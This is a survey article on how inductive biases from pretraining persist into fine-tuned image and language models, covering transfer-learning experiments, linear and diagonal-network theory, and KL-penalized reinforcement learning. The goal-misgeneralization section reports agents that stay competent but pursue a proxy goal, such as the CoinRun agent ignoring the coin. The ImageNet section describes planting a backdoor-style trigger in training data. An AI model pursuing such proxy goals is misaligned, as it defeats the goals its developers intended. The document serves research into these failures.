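# Inductive biases inherited from a model's original purpose as a source of misgeneralization

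## What a reused model brings with it

Machine-learning systems usually contain parts built for a different job. An engineer who needs a program to sort animal photographs generally takes a network that can already label everyday pictures and trains it a little further, because this is quicker and normally more accurate than starting from an empty network. Along with the old network's skills, the new system inherits its ways of generalizing, which sometimes cause systematic errors in the new job.

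Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) describe one such error in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. They took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose many classes include tennis balls. They trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, none of them tennis balls. When they pasted a yellow circle onto the CIFAR-10 photographs, the classifier's answers became heavily skewed towards some classes. The circle did not skew the answers of a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10.

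Pretraining is the first, large training run, on a general task such as labelling photographs or predicting text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model, called the base model, on a new task or for new behaviour. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that training is usually split this way because data for general tasks are plentiful, while data for the task at hand may be scarce. Language models now go through several later stages, together called post-training, that turn a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, follow one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through three such stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers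 a program can check.

### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose that in a set of training photographs, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. The rules "has the shape of a cow" and "has grass in it" both label every training photograph correctly, but they give different labels to a photograph of a cow on a beach. Which rule a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. "Bias" is a neutral term here. Gordon and DesJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

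Every learner needs an inductive bias to generalize, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove this by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. If a rule assigns one of k labels to each of n possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs, then exactly k^(n−m) rules agree with what it has seen. For any unseen input and any of the k labels, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these rules assign that label to that input. Because this number is the same for every label, a learner that treats all the rules as equally likely does no better than a blind guess on unseen inputs.

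In one worked example, the inputs and labels are both the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so 0 goes to 0. But the rule x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits just as well and sends 0 to 9. This cubic rule looks contrived, but preferring the simple one already requires a bias. The simple rule belongs to a small family, the 361 straight-line rules, and a small family is less likely to contain a rule that fits by chance. The cubic rule also belongs to a family of 361, all the rules that begin x³ − 4x², so family size gives no reason to prefer the straight lines.

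Experience with earlier problems does not avoid this limitation. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of problems, treating each whole problem as a single data point, and find that the past problems are equally consistent with every possible next one. Pretraining is experience with an earlier problem, so it can supply a strong bias but cannot guarantee that the bias suits the next problem.

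Researchers disagree about how much the counting argument matters in practice. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) maintains that the theorems of that name, which include the counting argument, should play no part in how people choose models. Similar flexible networks now work for images, text and tables, and a soft preference for simplicity helps a great deal. The two positions can be reconciled, because counting gives equal weight to all rules, most of them patternless, and the tasks people care about are not a random sample of those rules. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) makes a more useful point for reused models, which is that the bias has to be stronger when there are fewer training examples and the problem is harder. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so much of what the model learns from them depends on its bias.

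### When the wrong rule wins

A model misgeneralizes when it does well on its training data but behaves wrongly in a systematic way on new inputs. For example, a cow classifier that has learned to detect grass misgeneralizes when it labels an empty meadow a cow. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) state formally in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the risk exists whenever two settings of a network's parameters both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects, such as the parameters' initial values.

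Some failures of this kind look purposeful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of these failures, using the term "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. The researchers used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach an agent to play a platform game called CoinRun. The agent was rewarded only for getting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

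This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues something other than the intended goal. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and in training it could follow an expert bot that took the correct route. With a bot that took a wrong route, the agent still followed and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. When the researchers turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck. Getting stuck is also misgeneralization, but it does not involve pursuing a wrong goal, and it is less harmful because an agent that stands still collects no penalties.

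Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and what it does there must fit some other task, but the network need not represent a goal internally. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the developer chose the right reward, as in CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the system receives an imperfect stand-in for what its developers want.

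Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach real skill, and some substitute goal must match the intended one in training but differ from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both, so they expect the outcome to depend mostly on whether the biases of the model and the training algorithm favour the substitute. They did not measure this, but it is why inherited biases matter for goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal counterpart, in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, and training can yield an agent that pursues the wrong one with its abilities intact. The closest case to reuse is agents that learn to seek one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement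 Learning* (2026) finds that a model with only a few parameters, based on the psychology of associative learning, fits such agents' preferences well.

### How a bias carries over

An inherited bias is an inductive bias that comes from a component's earlier purpose and persists after someone reuses the component. It can come from the network's design, its input format, or its pretrained weights. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so it favors local patterns before it has seen any data (an architectural prior). This preference suits photographs, but it remains when the same design is used on other kinds of input. A language model receives text in chunks from a tokenizer, which uses a method from data compression, and the chunks may not line up with the digits of a number or the letters of a word. The weights are the numerical settings that pretraining leaves behind,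 and they hold whatever the network learned during that training.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but ordinarily leaves its design and tokenizer as they were, so it can at most train the weights to compensate for a bias in either. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* also counts the training algorithm and the training data as sources of inductive bias, but engineers normally choose those afresh for the new task, in which case they are not inherited.

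Most of what carries over is useful. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) trained the text model RoBERTa to flag toxic comments, both with its pretraining and from random weights. It was right 94.3% of the time with pretraining and 67.4% without. On a second task, identifying people's occupations from their online biographies, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. In a mathematical analysis of a simplified network, Anguita and colleagues find that a network able to both reuse and refine its old features generalizes better when the new task relies on a subset of them. Discarding the old weights to remove the yellow-circle error would also lose these benefits.

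### Other causes of the same errors

An error in a fine-tuned model is not by itself evidence of an inherited bias, because it may come from a flaw in the new task's data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on the ink marks doctors sometimes draw on the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous. The ink was correlated with the diagnosis in the training photographs, so relying on it would have helped any network trained on them, whatever the network had learned before.

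The training procedure can also be a source of bias. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. They label a picture of a knife with an elephant's skin "elephant", while people label it "knife". In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) traced much of this effect to random cropping, a routine training step that often cuts off the object's outline, though the networks' small local filters are also a natural suspect. Among pictures for which it named either the shape or the texture correctly, a standard network went by shape 19.5% of the time. Training with central crops raised this to 28.4%. Larger random crops combined with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

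Chance can also affect how a model generalizes. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the starting weights. The networks did equally well on ordinary test data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. An error that appears with some seeds but not others is hard to attribute to ink marks in the training data or to the base model alone, because every run shared both.

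### Telling the causes apart

The simplest way to test whether a bias is inherited is to train a comparison model on the new task only, with no pretraining. In the tennis-ball experiment, this model learned from the same small photographs but did not react to the circle, which suggests that the pretrained model's reaction came from its ImageNet weights.

Steed and colleagues ran the same comparison and got the opposite result. Their occupation classifier, built on RoBERTa, recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she". A version without pretraining showed nearly the same pattern of gaps across 28 occupations (a correlation of 0.93), and the make-up of the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the variation. This suggests that stereotypes in RoBERTa's pretraining text were not the main source of the gaps. For toxic comments the correlation was weaker,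 at 0.64. Pretraining did apparently help some errors persist, since changes to the fine-tuning data could sometimes shift the errors of the model without pretraining but not those of the pretrained model.

The control discards the old weights but keeps the old design and tokenizer, so it cannot test their influence. It also tends to perform worse, as the 67.4% shows, and may make different mistakes for that reason alone. It is hardly an option for large language models, because fine-tuning sets are far too small to teach a network a language from scratch.

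Swap experiments change one ingredient (the architecture, the base model or the data) and hold the rest fixed. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the two sets of instruction data that normally go with them. They fine-tuned each model on each set, with three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate appeals more than one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, which suggests that the biases came mainly from pretraining. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two other open models,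 showed the same pattern.

The separation is modest, and OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and training data, so the experiment traces the biases to before fine-tuning but doesn't show which of these differences produced them. Hermann and colleagues could be more specific because they compared architectures on the same pictures. They found that networks that replace convolution with self-attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly, had about as much texture bias as ordinary convolutional networks.

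A related test that takes less work than the swap is to ask the base model the same questions, if its developers have published it. When Vo and colleagues asked the fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B for a random popular butterfly, it answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30, and it still did so 93% of the time when they reworded the question, for instance as a choice of butterfly for a birthday invitation. Favourites that survive such rewording turned up on 9.8% of 4,442 questions in the pretrained model and on 12.6% after the last stage of post-training. Favourites that depend on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. The better a favourite held up to rewording after supervised fine-tuning, the more often it matched the pretrained model's top answer, from 20.7% of the time for the least robust favourites to 62.3% for the most robust. This doesn't prove that the answers were inherited, because the pretraining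 and fine-tuning text may both mention monarchs more than other butterflies. Steed and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for the link they found between RoBERTa's biases before and after fine-tuning.

Another test is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the error disappears, as Hermann and colleagues did with random crops. This confirms the cause only if the change could not have fixed the error in some other way. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the CoinRun failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Their result shows that data can override the preference for running right, but not where the preference came from. Similarly, training on photographs of cows on beaches would eliminate the grass rule, whether the model learned it because of an earlier training run, filters that favour local patterns, or luck.

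## Why retraining can leave an old preference in place

Engineers adapt a pretrained network in two main ways. In fixed-feature transfer, they freeze all the old weights and train only a new last layer. In full fine-tuning, they let every weight change. The yellow circle skewed the CIFAR-10 classifier's answers after both kinds of training. Frozen layers keep any preference they had, but layers that are free to change often keep it too, partly because of simple algebra.

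### Directions the new data leave alone

Salman and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of this score is its answer. Training uses gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error on an input x with label y is half the squared gap between the score w·x and y, then its gradient is

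(w·x − y) x

The part in brackets is a single number, so the gradient is a multiple of the input itself. Each training step therefore adds a combination of training inputs to the weights. If a direction is at right angles to all the training inputs, the weights never move along it. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, changes only the number in the brackets.

Suppose pretraining left a classifier with weights (0, 2), so it ignores the first number in its input and relies on the second. The new task is to report the sign of the first number, and the two training inputs are (1, 0), labeled +1, and (−1, 0), labeled −1. The second number is zero in both, so its weight has zero gradient and stays at 2. Training moves the first weight from 0 to 1, and the final weights (1, 2) give scores of exactly +1 and −1 on the two inputs. But on the new input (−1, 1), the score is −1 + 2 = +1,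 which has the wrong sign. A classifier that started from (0, 0) would have ended at (1, 0), which fits the training data equally well and gives the new input the correct score of −1.

Fine-tuning a linear classifier must leave its weights unchanged in some directions whenever there are fewer training examples than weights. A colour photograph 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so a classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 of them keeps its old weights in at least 149,528 independent directions. Many of these directions are harmless because later photographs hardly vary in them either. The argument is weaker for deep networks. It still holds for the first layer, whose gradient is a combination of the inputs (or of small patches of them in a convolutional network), but the inputs to later layers change during training.

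Weight decay, a standard technique, does act on the neglected weights, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. In the example above, with a step size (learning rate) of 0.01, a decay strength of 0.01, and the error averaged over the two inputs, each step multiplies the old second weight by 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999. The first weight comes within 1% of its final value of 0.99 after about 450 steps, by which time the second has fallen only from 2 to 1.91. The answer to (−1, 1) becomes correct when the second weight drops below the first, after about 7,000 steps, long after an engineer watching only the training error would have stopped.

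Real fine-tuning often uses much weaker decay. For one cat-and-dog classifier, Salman and colleagues set a learning rate of at most 0.005 and a decay strength of 0.00005. They also used momentum, which made each step roughly ten times as effective. With these settings, decay alone would need about 280,000 steps to halve an old weight, but the run lasted about 100 steps.

The result also depends on the loss. Under logistic loss, the old weight stays at 2, but the first weight keeps growing because a larger score always lowers the loss when a straight line can separate the classes. Without decay, the first weight passes 2 after about 840 steps, and the model then classifies (−1, 1) correctly. The old preference remains, so at that point the model would still misclassify an input with a larger second number, such as (−1, 2).

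### What pretraining can and cannot repair

The same algebra explains why pretraining often helps, because a useful old weight survives retraining in the same way as a harmful one. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a general version for logistic loss, on data for which a best fit exists. Gradient descent ends at the sum of two sets of weights. One depends only on the new data, and the other is the part of the starting weights at right angles to those data. In the worked example, these are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The starting weights therefore don't affect the model's outputs on combinations of the training inputs, but they do affect how it extends to other inputs.

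Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude from this, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model with inputs unlike any in its new training data but does not correct a misleading pattern within those data. Suppose the new training data are photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the proportions are reversed in later use, pretraining should not help, because the training data already included every combination of animal and setting. Pretraining may help if the training photographs were all taken by day and the later ones show the animals at night.

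The researchers tested the rule by altering ImageNet in four ways and comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch that had the same ordinary accuracy. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when a colour tint matched the label in training but not in testing, or when only the class frequencies changed. It gave a substantial advantage when test pictures had tints the model had never seen, or were upside down.

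Existing test sets showed a similar contrast. Among 55 pretrained models, the largest advantage on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of very similar photographs, was 1.80%, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some models did far better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. On satellite images, pretraining and retraining the last layer on balanced data corrected largely different mistakes, and combining them corrected most of the mistakes that either corrected alone.

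A misleading pattern in the new data needs a different remedy, but a small dataset without the pattern can be enough. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men, so a classifier of hair colour can do well by relying on gender. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, on all of CelebA, and it was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. They then fine-tuned it on just 64 pictures, made up of 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed. This version was accurate and much more robust. Models trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but needed many more pairs to become comparably accurate.

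The rule implies that fine-tuning data can override an inherited bias in situations the data cover well. The occupation classifier in the previous section is consistent with this, since its gaps followed the fine-tuning data. The old model's preferences matter most in situations the data don't cover well, which are also where engineers rely on pretraining for help.

### Extractability and evidence

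Some training data contain only a few counterexamples to the wrong rule. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) examines how many a model needs before it drops that rule. The paper starts from a failure of BERT, a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two contain the same words, even though 10% of the training examples with such an overlap contradicted this rule. BERT also had the information it needed to tell the sentences apart, since a separate classifier could recover who did what to whom from its internal representations more than 90% of the time.

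Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. The first is extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect the feature from the pretrained model's representations. They measured it by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has those representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly has a short description. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) had introduced this use of the measure, which reflects both how accurately a classifier can detect a feature and how much effort that takes. The second quantity is the evidence in the fine-tuning data, the share of examples in which the unwanted feature appears without the right one.

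An initial experiment trained a small network with no pretraining to classify sequences of ten numbers. The unwanted feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the right feature was the presence of a 1, the two features were about equally easy to detect, with description lengths of roughly 300 and 360 bits. The network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training examples had a 2 but no 1. When the right feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about 398,000 bits, and the network kept using the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. A network's architecture can therefore make one feature easier to detect than another before any pretraining.

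The researchers then fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the right feature was subject-verb agreement and the unwanted one was a singular noun just before the verb. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model became almost perfect. The easier the right feature was to extract relative to the unwanted one, the smaller this share tended to be. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When the right feature was the easier one, models tended to adopt it without any counterexamples.

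Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Showing this would require using intermediate training to make a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the fine-tuned model uses it more. Their results also limit how literally one can take the linear theorem. In the theorem, the starting weights make no difference once the new data cover a direction, but these language models needed different amounts of evidence depending on which features they could already extract easily. A deep network trained for a limited time may not reach a solution that depends only on the new data.

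### Learning a feature and learning to prefer it

How easily a model can extract a feature doesn't fully explain how it comes to prefer that feature during pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) distinguished whether a model can detect a feature from whether it tends to rely on it. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

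Each model then learned 20 tasks in which a linguistic rule and a surface rule fitted the training sentences equally well. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". In the test sentences, the two rules gave different labels. In control tasks, where only one rule fitted, most models did nearly perfectly even after little pretraining, but the models pretrained on the least text did poorly on two of the four linguistic features.

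Detecting the linguistic features was not enough to make the models prefer them. All 12 versions generally chose the surface rule when both rules fitted. Only RoBERTa-base consistently leaned towards the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. The researchers also replaced a small part of the training data with sentences that fitted only the linguistic rule. Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to switch to that rule. The 1-billion-word models switched when the sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data, and the 10-million-word and 100-million-word models switched at between 0.3% and 1%. The 1-million-word models never fully switched.

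The results also depended on the type of surface rule. Most models preferred a linguistic rule to one based on sentence length, but strongly preferred a rule based on title case to a linguistic one. The figure of 30 billion words needs some caution because RoBERTa-base was also trained on a wider range of text than the other 12 models. The trend among those 12 supports the broader point that models take longer to learn to prefer a feature than to represent it. Checking that a model can represent the right feature is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will use that feature after fine-tuning.

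### How the starting weights set the bias

In the linear example, the classifier kept part of its old answer, but pretraining can still affect which features a network uses when the old answers are gone before fine-tuning begins. Anguita and colleagues analyse such a case in a two-layer diagonal linear network, where each input feature has its own path through the layers. Multiplying the weights along a feature's path gives its coefficient, and the output is the sum of the features times their coefficients. After pretraining, the researchers reset the output weights to a chosen size and adjust the first layer so that all the coefficients cancel to zero. A feature that pretraining used heavily still keeps large first-layer weights.

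Suppose that many sets of coefficients fit the new data exactly. The theory gives the set that training reaches if it proceeds in infinitely small steps until no error remains. It is the set with the lowest total cost, where the cost of giving a feature the coefficient z is

q(z) = (s/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/s²) + (2z/s) · arcsinh(2z/s)]

and s differs from feature to feature:

s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + g²

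Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and g is the size of the reset output weights. The number λ ranges from −1, when the output layer starts out much larger than the first layer, to 1, when it starts out much smaller. A larger s lowers the penalty on a coefficient, and s grows with the size of b, so features that pretraining used have a smaller penalty when they are used again.

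The formula shows how strong this effect can be. Let c be 0.001 and let λ and g be zero. Suppose two features agree on every fine-tuning example, so the new data do not favour either one, but pretraining gave one a coefficient of 1 and the other a coefficient of 0. Their values of s are about 2.002 and 0.004. The lowest-penalty solution divides the total coefficient between them in proportion to s, so the old feature gets 99.8% of it. With the same data and c at 1,000, the values of s are almost identical, and each feature gets about half.

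Anguita and colleagues distinguish four fine-tuning regimes. They call a regime "rich" if the network reshapes its features, which favours solutions that use only a few features, and "lazy" if the features barely change.

| Regime | Starting weights | What fine-tuning keeps small | Influence of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, pretraining-independent | First layer relatively small, output weights reset near zero | The sum of the coefficients' sizes | None in the limit |
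| Lazy, pretraining-dependent | Small overall, first layer relatively large | The sum of squared coefficients, each divided by the size of the old one | Strong |
| Lazy, pretraining-independent | Large overall, or output weights reset to a large size | The plain sum of squared coefficients | None in the limit |
| Rich, pretraining-dependent | Intermediate values | A cost between these extremes | Partial |

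They also prove that a network cannot have both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for few features. The best compromise depends on the task. Strong dependence on pretraining works best when the new task uses all the features of the old one, and independence from pretraining works best when it uses none of them. The intermediate regime produces the advantage mentioned earlier on tasks that need only some of the old features.

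Experiments on ordinary networks broadly agree with the theory. The researchers pretrained a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs and fine-tuned it on the other two, for each of 50 random splits. Shrinking the early layers' weights before pretraining improved accuracy on the new classes, while enlarging the whole network's starting weights reduced it. Shrinking the last layer's weights before fine-tuning helped with a moderate number of examples. Small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also generally did better at modular arithmetic when their input layer started with smaller weights.

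These tests measured accuracy on the new task, not whether an unwanted preference survived, and the accuracies did not always follow the order of the starting scales. A ResNet also has nonlinear layers and shortcuts between layers that the theory leaves out, and the experiments did not control how many features the old and new tasks shared. The exact formula therefore applies only to the simplified network, but in other networks the starting scales of different layers probably still affect how much fine-tuning depends on old features. Someone who downloads a finished model can still rescale the last layer, but cannot change the scales used before pretraining.

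### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for change

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and this makes the influence of the old model explicit. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new model's answers of log(π_new/π_base), where π is the probability that a model gives to an answer. Training then tries to maximize

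average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result in a few lines, though it uses β for the inverse quantity. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum, r − (1/β) · [log(π_new/π_base) + 1] has to equal the same constant for every answer, where r is that answer's reward. Rearranging gives

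π_new ∝ π_base · exp(β·r)

The new model is the old one with each probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, then rescaled so the total is 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that the same form appeared earlier in statistical physics and control theory, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

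Suppose a model follows a habit with probability 0.9 and does the alternative with probability 0.1, and the alternative earns one unit more reward. At β = 1, the alternative's weight becomes 0.1 × e, or about 0.27, against 0.9 for the habit, so its probability is 23%. That probability rises to 50% when β is about 2.2 and to 69% at β = 3. If the base model had given the alternative a probability of only one in a thousand, β = 3 would raise it to just 2%, and an answer with probability zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. If the habit and the alternative earn the same reward, the odds remain nine to one at every β.

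The formula describes the best possible result under the penalty, which a real training run may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base. Stopping early also limits how far a habit can shift.

Many different models may solve a new task equally well. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) finds that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends towards the solution with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. In experiments with language models and robot controllers, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did at similar performance on the new task. The paper focuses on useful skills, but KL divergence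 does not distinguish a skill from a bad habit, so training that stays close to the original model should tend to preserve both unless the reward separates them.

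## Image classifiers: cues learned from ImageNet that survive in new tasks

ImageNet is one of the most common starting points for reused image models. The standard version has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, ranging from household objects to 118 kinds of dog. A classifier trained on it scores each picture against every class, and training adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's score. Salman and colleagues list driving, radiology and satellite-image analysis among the fields that reuse pretrained networks. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network has become routine even for medical images, which look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

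### A planted yellow square

Salman and colleagues first planted a cue so that they would know its source. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs without changing the labels. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on the altered collection, then retrained it on new tasks whose training pictures contained no squares. The method adapts the backdoor attack, in which an attacker hides a trigger pattern in someone else's training data.

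Their measure of success was the probability that adding the square turns a correct answer into a wrong one:

Pr[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

Here C is the classifier, T adds the square to the picture x, and y is the correct label. A square can cause errors in any network by covering something important, so the researchers compared networks pretrained on the marked photographs with networks pretrained on ordinary ImageNet. The two pretraining sets differ only in the squares, which makes this a cleaner comparison than one with a network that had no pretraining.

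The square caused more errors in the networks pretrained on marked photographs, across a range of new tasks. The effect was consistent in fixed-feature transfer, where only the last layer changes, and weaker but still present after full fine-tuning. In repeat tests on CIFAR-10 with other standard networks, the bias again carried over in fixed-feature transfer, but after full fine-tuning all of them were less affected than ResNet-18.

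Marking more photographs made the original network more sensitive to the square, but the sensitivity that remained after transfer showed no clear relation to the number marked. Even a small share of marked photographs was enough for some sensitivity to remain. This is surprising because an old weight in a linear classifier survives at its full size, so one would expect a stronger preference to transfer more strongly. One possible explanation is that transfer to new labels discards the old last layer, which held the final link between the square and dogs. The earlier layers still respond to the square, and a few marked photographs may be enough to create that response. The new last layer may then give the response some weight by accident, since no new training picture contains a square that would correct that weight.

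The researchers also added squares to the new training pictures, spread evenly across the classes so that a square did not predict the class. This removed the bias under full fine-tuning, but some of it remained when layers were frozen.

### People, faces and tennis balls

Real photographs contain subtler cues than yellow squares, such as the presence of people. Salman and colleagues chose pictures of dogs and cats from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, so that people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. A network trained on these pictures was more likely to label a picture "dog" when it included a person. They then retrained the network on 485 new pictures of each animal, all without people. Its predictions remained highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether they retrained one layer or all of them.

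They next trained networks to tell old faces from young ones, using celebrity photographs from CelebA. One training set was skewed, with 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men, 4,000 old men and 1,000 old women. A comparison set had 2,500 faces in each group. They then retrained both networks on the same task with new faces. Even when the new faces were all women, half of them old, the network first trained on the skewed set still tended to call men old and women young.

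Adding men did not solve the problem. Men made up 20% of each age group in one new set and half in another, which had 2,500 faces in each of its four groups. Gender was uncorrelated with age in both sets. In every case, including full fine-tuning, the network first trained on the skewed faces remained more sensitive to gender than the one first trained on the balanced faces.

| Old cue | New training pictures | Last layer retrained | All layers retrained |
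|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Bias remained | Bias remained, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over the classes | Some bias remained | Bias removed |
| People near dogs | No people | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Gender as a sign of age | Women only, half of them old | Bias remained | Bias remained |
| Gender as a sign of age | Men and women, with the same age split | Bias remained | Bias remained |

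New data can be balanced in two ways. The women-only set had no link between gender and age because gender never varied, so nothing in it contradicted the old link. The sets with evenly spread squares or with both men and women did contradict the old cue, but they removed the bias in only one of the four combinations tested, the square with all layers retrained.

For the remaining experiments, the researchers looked for existing features that were closely tied to one ImageNet class and easy to paste onto other pictures, rather than planting a feature or selecting a skewed subset. Pasting a chain-link pattern onto ImageNet photographs shifted a standard network's predictions towards "chainlink fence", and a yellow circle shifted them towards "tennis ball". When the researchers pasted the chain-link pattern onto CIFAR-10 pictures, the predictions of fine-tuned networks were concentrated in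 one class, although CIFAR-10 has no class for fences. The predictions of networks trained only on CIFAR-10 remained spread almost evenly over the ten classes, as they had with the yellow circle.

Both cues also affected networks retrained to identify bird species and types of scene. The chain-link pattern also affected classifiers of flowers and food, and the circle affected a classifier of aircraft. These tests show that the old cues were still active, but not how often they cause mistakes on unaltered photographs.

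### How far new data can overwrite an old cue

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained a network to tell men from women, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognize other attributes in 1,024 CelebA photographs. For comparison, they pretrained three other networks to recognize hats, fringes or chubby faces. They measured bias as the difference between the classifier's false positive rates for women and men.

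The network pretrained on gender ended up more biased than all three others for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not for the other seven. An old gender cue was more likely to affect the new task when the attribute was strongly linked to gender in the new data, and when gender was easier to recognize than the attribute.

More training pictures usually reduced the difference. For earrings, it disappeared at about 512 pictures, and for eye bags at about 4,096. But in one set of COCO scenes where the objects strongly predicted gender, increasing the number of pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the difference between the pretrained networks. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the cue from pretraining was too useful there for the network to lose.

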